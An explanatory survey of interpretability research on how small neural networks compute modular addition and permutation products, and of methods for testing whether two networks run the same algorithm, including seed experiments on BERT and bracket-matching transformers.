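The exact Chinese remainder theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a sum modulo 91 can be found from the same sum modulo 7 and modulo 13. Suppose the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on leave the first remainder, and 10, 23, 36 and so on leave the second. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, so that is the answer. Each of these evenly spaced lists is called a coset.

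A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but placing the numbers on a circle can group them similarly. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it by 17 × 7/59 turns, which is two full turns plus about 6°. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours on this circle, and a neuron tuned to 0 responds to all five almost equally. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. 0 and 7 are hard to tell apart at frequency 17, but at frequency 3 they are 128° apart.

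In this procedure, the network uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that become active when the answer falls in a particular approximate coset. The output adds up these neurons' contributions, and only the right answer has strong support at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network adds the cosine scores of m randomly chosen frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. If

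m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores more than δm below the right one. For modulus 59, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6. Five frequencies therefore give at least a 90% chance that the right answer scores 5 and every wrong answer less than 4.5. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and so did the number of frequencies in trained MLPs and in transformers with both kinds of attention.

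Their experiments covered networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In MLPs, for many of those settings, they could replace the input to every neuron with a fitted combination of waves and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers, first-layer neurons fitted the same simple form, but fitting later layers also required waves in a + b. For the composite modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. This tendency is the most specific evidence for a link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since merely adding angles would not obviously favor those frequencies.

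The account is less informative about Clocks and Pizzas. Its definition of an approximate coset is so broad that any neuron that follows a wave qualifies, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Both methods are built from waves, so they fit the definition almost automatically. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. At that level of description, it is reasonable to call Clocks and Pizzas one algorithm.

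The lower level can still matter to someone inspecting a network. Under the shared template, an inspector looks for waves at a few frequencies, but a Pizza, unlike a Clock, is weak on nearly opposite numbers. To predict which inputs will fail, the inspector needs to know which of the two the network runs.

### The same disc in both networks

In a second reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (December 2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues challenge the distinction at the lower level too. They argue that networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention form the same representation, and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

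Their argument starts from what they call simple neurons. Before ReLU, a simple neuron in the first MLP layer receives one wave in a plus one wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine where each wave peaks. Addition treats a and b alike, so one might expect the two phases to be equal. In that case the neuron's input is

cos φ · (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ · (sin wa + sin wb)

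Neurons of that frequency have different values of φ but share the two sums in brackets. The group therefore encodes only two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for every pair a and b, they fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the group encodes four quantities, the coordinates of a and of b separately, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In a Clock, the neurons would depend only on a + b and the points would form a circle.

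The theorem excludes the circle largely by assumption. It assumes simple neurons, each of which adds a wave in a to a wave in b. Such a sum is never a wave in a + b alone, so a layer of these neurons cannot be a Clock. The theorem also assumes that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution and are not limited to a few isolated values. Whether any of these assumptions hold in trained networks has to be measured.

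Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made the most direct measurement, using the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked for the directions in which each group's activity varied most. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group they examined, and the activity formed a disc when plotted along them. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, a dependence on distance that was supposed to identify Pizza networks.

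They then trained hundreds more networks and recorded which input pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, a should be close to b in this pair, and it usually was under both kinds of attention. A statistical distance between the results for the two kinds of attention was 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.17 or more between either of them and MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them. Those MLPs formed the torus. They also tested networks with one to three layers, using 100 seeds for each model, and counted holes in the representations to distinguish discs, which have none, from circles, which have one. With either kind of attention, the representations in first layers were mostly discs, while those in later layers were discs or circles.

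This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer start from the same kind of representation. It does not make their whole computations identical, and some of the paper's own results show differences:

- Some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contained a wave in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak multiplier, too weak to turn the whole layer into a Clock.
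- Networks with ordinary attention spread widely on both of the older measures and overlapped with constant-attention networks, so neither measure always identifies the type. But the averages still differed. For gradient symmetricity the statistical distance was about 0.77, which one of the paper's tables classes as very strong and its text as small.

The scores of the original modulo-113 network also fit poorly with a pure Pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from the Pizza formula and found that Clock-type waves explained 81% of their variance. The formulas give the same proportion for any frequency. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, Clock-type waves explained 95%, so its final scores depended less on the difference between a and b than a pure Pizza's would. A network could have a disc in its first layer and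 still produce such scores, because the ReLU units and output weights come after the disc.

Theory partly supports the assumption of simple neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks trained on a generalised version of the task, each neuron converges to a single frequency and its output phase equals the sum of its input phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the phases align when the two inputs share a phase φ. If the output phase is χ, then φ and χ rotate in opposite directions at a rate proportional to sin(2φ − χ) until χ = 2φ. The neuron then raises the scores of the answers that match the inputs it responds to.

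Training does not always make a neuron specialise in one frequency, however. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a case in which a lone neuron ends up spreading its energy equally over all frequencies. For modulus 59, each frequency would hold only 2/58 of the total, or about 3%. This failure occurs for a range of starting weights. But the result concerns only a single neuron, and the measurements on full networks suggest that most neurons do specialise.

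Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, and later work has not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes networks as solving modular addition by rotations on a circle. The paper mainly studies modular multiplication, for which earlier analyses had found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. Reordering the numbers by their discrete logarithm, which converts multiplication into addition, revealed only a few frequencies in the same kind of network. The apparent difference between the algorithms for addition and multiplication had come from the coordinates researchers used to describe them.

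Sager and colleagues treated the Pizza as a separate algorithm and looked for it in networks trained with many different learning rules. They found no Pizzas, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 throughout. But their networks receive the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured high distance irrelevance for that design, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

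### Differences that remain

Even if Clock and Pizza are versions of one procedure, networks can still differ observably, for example in the number of frequencies they learn, which depends strongly on architecture. McCracken and colleagues report that an MLP with one hidden layer and fixed input codes learns every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduces this to a handful. They do not know why, and they leave open whether the two kinds of network learn something significantly different that existing analyses miss.

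Networks with the same architecture can spread a computation over different numbers of neurons. Sager and colleagues kept the data and starting weights the same and changed only how training scaled the updates to each neuron. In a layer of 256 neurons trained on addition modulo 31, ordinary training spread the computation over the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, that number rose to about 254. Both networks passed the same tests for the angle-adding algorithm, and their test accuracies were 99.8% and 97.6%, respectively.

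The spread-out network held up better when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated network could lose more of its least important neurons, and it adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. A researcher who isolated the circuit by removing unimportant neurons would therefore get very different circuits from two networks that run the same algorithm.

Describing these networks as running the same algorithm also leaves much of the variation in their scores unexplained. The fitted waves alone classified every test pair correctly, but they explained only 57% of the variance in the concentrated network's scores and 42% in the spread-out network's. The unexplained part agreed only weakly between networks with different starting weights, which suggests that it did not come from a second shared algorithm.

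The networks without circular embeddings are the least understood. Zhong and colleagues found some whose embeddings lay along a line and others that traced looping three-dimensional curves, but left detailed analysis to later work. Under their strict cutoff, a network counted as circular only if the four main directions of its embedding matched pure waves almost perfectly. Plotting waves of different frequencies against one another can produce looping curves, so some of these networks may still compute with waves. The neuron-level fits of McCracken and colleagues make this more plausible, but they do not explain the line-shaped embeddings.

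## Group multiplication and the tests for whether two networks run the same algorithm

Modular addition is one of many group operations, in which a rule combines any two items of a set into a third and every item has an inverse that undoes it. Performing one rearrangement after another is also a group operation. Three research teams studied networks trained on rearrangements and explained them in three different ways. Their disagreement raises the more general problem of how to test whether two networks run the same algorithm.

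A permutation rearranges a row of five cards, and the product ab means applying b first and then a. The order matters. If b swaps the first two cards and a reverses the row, ab turns ABCDE into BACDE and then EDCAB, whereas ba gives DECBA. The 120 permutations of five cards form the group S₅, which has 14,400 ordered pairs (a, b). A network for this task receives labels for a and b that don't indicate what either permutation does, and it scores all 120 possible products.

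### One template, different building blocks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on some of the pairs until they also got the other pairs right. Their explanation relies on assigning a matrix ρ(a) to every permutation a, so that multiplying matrices mirrors multiplying permutations:

ρ(a)·ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The term "matrix representation" distinguishes it from a network's representation of its input. S₅ has six basic matrix representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The smallest, called sign, assigns 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation and one other use 4 × 4 matrices, two use 5 × 5 and one uses 6 × 6.

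Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network works in three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, ab and c⁻¹ cancel out and the trace is at its maximum. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of cards that stay in place, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer one swap away scores 2. The sign representation gives the top score to 60 of the 120 candidates, so it cannot identify the answer alone, but it does penalise one-swap errors. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives the right answer 5 and the best wrong answer 2, so the lead grows from 2 to 3.

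The angle-adding method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a separate matrix representation, and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the scores correlated with the traces of only two matrix representations, standard (0.77) and sign (0.51). Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest lowered the loss. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 dealt with the standard representation, 7 with sign, and 2 were never active. The multiplication step was harder to see, because only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons for the standard representation reflected the product ab, and most of the remainder reflected a and b separately. But when the researchers removed the part for ab, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than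 random guessing.

They then trained the same design on S₅ from 50 seeds. Most networks used two matrix representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more. The second 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. Networks also learned the representations in different orders, although sign usually came first. In a comparison of seven groups, with four seeds each, transformers consistently used fewer matrix representations than MLPs, despite having more weights.

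All the networks appeared to follow the three-step template. Chughtai and colleagues therefore see evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles but the features and circuits each one learns are somewhat arbitrary. They see evidence against strong universality, which would require every similarly trained network to learn the same features and circuits.

This variation is more substantial than that in frequencies between addition networks. Relabelling the numbers modulo a prime can turn one frequency into another, but no relabelling of permutations can turn single numbers into 4 × 4 matrices. Someone who had studied a network that used only the sign and standard representations would not know what to look for in one that used a 5 × 5 representation, even if both followed the template.

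Theory offers one reason why the seed matters. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* shows that each neuron settles on a single frequency, and that this result extends to the matrix representations of any finite group. For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, the paper also shows that the representation strongest in a neuron at the start is almost always the one it learns, and that each representation is equally likely to be learned. The proof assumes that units square their input instead of applying ReLU, and that the network trains on every pair. It does not explain why some representations of S₅ are more common than others.

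### A rival explanation based on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅, the group of permutations of five items. They concluded that the networks did not multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of a permutation's sign. They argue that the networks instead compute where individual items end up.

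Consider a neuron that tests whether ab moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Permutation b moves this card to some intermediate place, and a has to move it from there to place 1. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Intermediate place | Contribution of b if it moves the card there | Contribution of a if it moves a card from there to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
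| 5 | 4 | −4 |

Suppose b moves the card to place 2, which contributes −2. If a moves the card in place 2 to place 1, a contributes 2 and the sum is zero. If a instead moves the card in place 5 to place 1, the sum is −6. The sum is zero exactly when the two intermediate places match, which means ab moves the card from place 5 to place 1.

ReLU also turns −6 into zero, so this neuron alone can't distinguish some failures from a match. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active for those failures. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing which ones match identifies the permutation. Each active neuron rules out one combination, and the output weights favour the candidates that remain.

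The 24 permutations that move a given card to a given place form a coset, which corresponds to an evenly spaced list of numbers in modular addition. S₅ has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, and Stander and colleagues compared every neuron with all of them. In the S₅ networks and 100 more trained on permutations of six items, over 99.2% of neurons passed their test for following the cosets of some subgroup. Deleting the neurons that failed did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

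Stander and colleagues also tested their explanation by altering the networks. It predicts that reversing the sign of both contributions should not matter, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should prevent matching contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a single neuron could then detect every mismatch. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the networks had never been trained with that function. The researchers note that the matrix explanation does not predict this improvement.

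However, much of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. If ab and a candidate c send k cards to the same places, the trace for the standard representation is k − 1, so counting these agreements ranks the candidates in the same order as multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces, so the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues found in the scores would appear under either explanation.

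### Explanations converted into proofs of accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for a stricter test. If someone understands how a network works, they reasoned, this understanding should make it possible to guarantee the network's accuracy without trying every input. Their program takes a network and a proposed explanation and proceeds as follows:

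1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 10 and the real network could differ by at most 6, the real network must be right. The proportion of pairs where the lead exceeds the largest possible difference is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can make this guarantee weak but not false, because step 3 measures the discrepancy with the real network.

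Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. It leaves too much open, including the exact values that neurons assign to each coset, and omits the constants added to the output scores. The matrix explanation does not specify how ReLU units carry out the multiplication.

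Their own explanation combines the two. In the standard representation, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the matrix of each permutation merely shuffles them. A neuron uses two of these vectors, u and v, and a further vector q that is the same for the whole circuit:

activity = ReLU(u·ρ(a)q − q·ρ(b)v)

contribution to the score of c = −(u·ρ(c)v) × activity

The matrices only shuffle five vectors, so u·ρ(a)q can take at most five values, one for each coset. This explains the pattern that Stander and colleagues saw. The neuron also uses the entries of a single matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they have both properties. Both earlier teams had described real features of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

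A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of vectors. Its scores depend on a, b and c only through the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so running the idealised network on one input pair shows how it behaves on all 14,400. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input pair.

S₅ has two 4 × 4 representations, and the new explanation also accounts for why networks in the 50-seed experiment learned the standard one much more often. The other needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all six representations, how often networks learned each one follows the size of the smallest possible set of vectors, not the size of the matrices. The seed affects which representation a network learns, but the odds depend on how many neurons each one requires.

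The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but close to zero for about half. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks the vector q varied within the circuit, and these networks had higher loss and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some of the 25 pairs. All 100 had the same architecture and essentially perfect accuracy, so networks can differ in how completely they implement a circuit as well as in which matrix representation they use.

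An explanation can be true even if the guarantee derived from it is weak, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset explanation into a program may have been too pessimistic. But they also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network to which the coset explanation could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore only modest evidence for cosets. A successful proof supports an explanation more strongly, but so far the proofs have succeeded for only about half the networks.

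### Many explanations for one network

The three teams might have disagreed even if they had all studied the same network instead of each training their own, because incompatible explanations can fit a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

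Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual ways of explaining a network. One starts with the circuit and then works out what it does. They listed every possible circuit in the network and, for each one, deleted everything outside it. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with every neuron's activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

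The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two combinations of logic gates that compute XOR and searched for neurons that could correspond to the intermediate gates. To test a match, they replaced the activity of those neurons with their activity on a different input, made the equivalent change in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and the algorithm gave the same output. Researchers use this test, called an interchange intervention, because it examines cause and effect inside the network, not just correlations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

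As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

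Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers did.

The totals overstate how many different algorithms fit. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 45,543 may be minor variations of this kind. The networks are also much larger than XOR requires, which allows more alternatives. But two algorithms are enough to make the point, because both passed a demanding causal test in the same network.

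The common argument that two networks differ because one matches algorithm A and the other matches algorithm B fails if both networks match both algorithms. In that case, researchers have found a difference only between their explanations. To show that the networks differ, they have to apply the same test to both and get different results. The tests that separated Clocks from Pizzas did this, and counting which matrix representations appear in each network's weights is another such test. Claims of similarity have the same problem, since two networks can share one explanation and still differ under another.

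Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. An explanation that correctly predicts a network's behaviour, and shows how to change it, may be good enough for many purposes. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to control one model, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether approval of one model should extend to another. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes.

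### Comparing activity across altered copies

If naming the algorithm is unreliable, it may be better to compare networks without naming it. Sun and Toneva, who hand-wrote permutation detectors to illustrate different algorithms for one task, developed a method called Congruity to do this.

Their warning against defining an algorithm without a level of abstraction rests on a proof. Any network can be described as a single step from input to output, and at that level all networks with the same behaviour are equivalent. One can also build a larger network that runs two algorithms side by side and averages their identical outputs, so that both algorithms are valid descriptions of it. If any level of description is allowed, two networks count as running the same algorithm whenever they have the same behaviour.

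Congruity sets the level through the changes the researcher makes to each network. The researcher identifies components that do not affect task performance and alters them, producing many variants that presumably still run the original algorithm. Sun and Toneva's conference slides give the intuition that if two models share an algorithm, suitable changes can make one "look like" the other.

The method measures the distance between two networks by how poorly a linear map predicts the activity of one from the activity of the other, taking the worse of the two directions. It then estimates two probabilities:

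- p₁ is the probability that two variants of network 1 are closer to each other than a variant of network 1 is to a variant of network 2.
- p₂ is the same probability with the networks swapped.

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each probability is one half and the congruity is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both probabilities are 1 and the congruity is 0. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8, the congruity is 0.3.

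Sun and Toneva first tried the method on six networks built to detect permutations, whose algorithms they knew. Four used sorting and differed in their final check (one tests whether odd and even numbers alternate), and two looked for duplicates. The variants of these detectors had two to six layers and two to eight attention heads, so architecture alone could not reveal which networks shared an algorithm. Congruity was high between variants of the same detector, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding methods. The score therefore reflected broad similarity between algorithms as well as exact identity.

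Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuits, and compared their activity on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them.

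This agrees with the earlier findings and suggests that a small Pythia model could substitute for a large one on this task. But two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. The families also differ in architecture details and training data, so the experiment does not test whether models of one architecture can run different algorithms.

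A congruity score is informative only when there are comparable scores for networks whose relationship is already known. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity averaged 0.48 over all words, which they treated as the experiment's baseline. That is slightly higher than the 0.43 that indicated a family resemblance among the sorting methods.

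Sun and Toneva also identify two ways congruity can fail. Variants of one algorithm may differ so much from each other that they obscure its difference from another algorithm, or two different algorithms may happen to produce similar activity. A third failure is possible because the formula also gives a congruity of 1 when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0. This could happen if the variants of network 1 were tightly clustered and those of network 2 were scattered widely around them. The two sets would then receive a perfect score despite being easy to tell apart. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the problem.

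The method also requires the researcher to have interpreted the network well enough to know which components are unimportant. For the language models, this knowledge came from years of work on one task. If an altered component matters on inputs outside the test set, the comparison will miss its role.

### Comparing functions through the weights

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called tensor similarity that requires no test inputs. It applies to networks that use multiplication where ordinary networks use ReLU or similar functions. In the simplest case, each unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. The network is then a polynomial whose coefficients can be calculated from the weights.

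For example, a network with one unit might compute

(x₁ + x₂)·(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

Another network might use two units, one to square each input, and subtract the results. The weights are very different, but both networks have coefficients of 1 for x₁², −1 for x₂² and 0 for x₁x₂.

Tensor similarity treats the coefficients of each network as a long list and measures the angle between the two lists:

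similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coefficients, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the lengths of the coefficient lists, treated as vectors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues weight the coefficients so that the result equals the average agreement between the networks' outputs on random inputs from a bell-curve distribution. The similarity is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. For deep networks, the full list would be too long to write out, so the method works through the layers one at a time.

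Tensor similarity can detect differences that ordinary tests miss. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier on house numbers, then continued training with a small black diamond on 10% of the images, all labelled 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They measured how sharply each method separated snapshots of the network from before and after this change. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation of 0.09, comparing raw weights 0.15, and tensor similarity 0.24. Restricting tensor similarity to the output for 9 raised its separation to 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, at 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

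In a network trained on modular addition, tensor similarity also showed that the computation kept changing after accuracy on unseen pairs became perfect. The frequencies settled only near the end of training. In a third test, on a two-layer language model, tensor similarity revealed distinct stages of training that other measures showed less clearly. Each of these experiments compared snapshots from a single training run, so the results do not show how useful the measure is for networks trained from different seeds.

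The measure's main limitation is that it works only on networks built entirely from multiplications and sums, so an inspector cannot apply it to most current models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that networks built this way can perform about as well as ordinary ones. The measure also uses random inputs, which are unlike real images or text, so it may give too little weight to differences that matter in use or too much to differences that never arise.

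The measure also does not identify algorithms, although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present it as a check on internal logic. The two networks for x₁² − x₂² get a perfect score even though one multiplies a sum by a difference and the other subtracts two squares. The researchers' proposed next step, comparing networks component by component, could expose some differences of this kind.

The tests can also make the opposite error and report a difference where Nanda and colleagues saw one algorithm. Suppose two multiplicative networks add numbers as angles and get every sum right, but share no frequencies, like some of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of sums, so in the ideal case the networks' tensor similarity is exactly 0. Congruity would probably separate them too, because no linear map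 turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another.

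## Training runs that differ only in the random seed

Researchers cannot yet reverse-engineer a language model as completely as a network that adds numbers or combines permutations, but they can compare how models from different training runs behave. In a seed experiment, they train the same architecture many times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. They first check that the models perform about equally well on ordinary test data, then test them on out-of-distribution inputs. If the models disagree on those inputs, the architecture alone did not determine what they learned.

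### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Early seed experiments used artificial tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) moved to ordinary language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) 100 times. Every run began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

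The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A network can often get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which have the same words but different meanings.

On the ordinary test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

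Guessing would score 50% on these swaps and the average run scored 19%, so most runs relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best had not mastered the distinction. All the runs failed on some other types of sentence. None scored above 4% on passives, where the correct answer was that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". The shared starting point and data produced a lot of agreement, but one run's score on subject-object swaps would have been little help in predicting another's.

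McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points and that training favors none of them, so small random differences decide which one the network reaches. They expected even more variation from repeating BERT's original training as well.

The order of training examples can by itself change how well a model generalises. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. Every run of a model started from identical pretrained weights, so the runs differed only in how training grouped and ordered the examples. In the two setups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on all three out-of-distribution tests, while one or two did much worse on all three.

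### Two regions of weight space

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the 100 BERTs had all reached the same low point. They blended the weights of two models, A and B, in varying proportions:

blended weights = α·A + (1 − α)·B

They then measured the blend's loss on ordinary data as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss rises above the straight line between the two models' own losses, there is a barrier between the models. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier at that point is 0.3.

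Two models that both did well on the word-overlap test sentences had little or no barrier between them, and the same was true of two models that both did badly. Barriers were large when one model did well and the other did badly. Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line joining each pair. This produced two clusters, and a model's position relative to them predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap sentences.

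Models in the smaller cluster treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, but tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. Such a model would wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. The two groups therefore made different mistakes, and neither had learned the intended rule.

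Two networks can compute the same thing and still have a barrier between them, as two copies of one network usually would if their units were in different orders. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering within each attention head that would align the models, and the best match they found left every unit in place. They may have missed a better one, but all the runs started from the same BERT weights, so a large reordering during fine-tuning seems unlikely.

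Longer training did not generally bring the clusters together. In a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the edge of the shortcut cluster could drift into the other one, but those near its centre moved further in. The clusters were not sharply divided, since models near the boundary behaved a little like those on the other side. They also differed somewhat in their scores on the ordinary test.

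To find where in the network the two kinds of BERT differ, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one model directly to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on the ordinary task. They used the ten models that scored best on the word-overlap sentences and the ten that scored worst. Almost any combination worked when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When it was later, combinations within a group still worked, but combinations across groups lost significant accuracy.

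Someone who had studied the early layers of one of these BERTs could probably reuse that work on the others. However, all the runs took their early layers from the same pretrained model, so the result does not show that separately trained networks would have similar early layers.

### Runs that follow different rules

The BERT runs' scores varied widely, which makes it hard to say exactly what each run learned. Results are easier to interpret when two simple rules both fit the training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

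The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires the brackets to nest. Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `)`. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On 1,000 strings where the two rules give different answers, most networks fell into two groups, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule.

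The settings also affected which rule a network learned. The networks covered 18 combinations of settings, including different depths, with 15 seeds for each. No network with one layer learned to nest. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the seed as well as the settings.

A small third group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. These networks could not have judged ordinary strings this way, because they would have accepted half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. If so, a single network can use one procedure on ordinary strings and another on unfamiliar ones.

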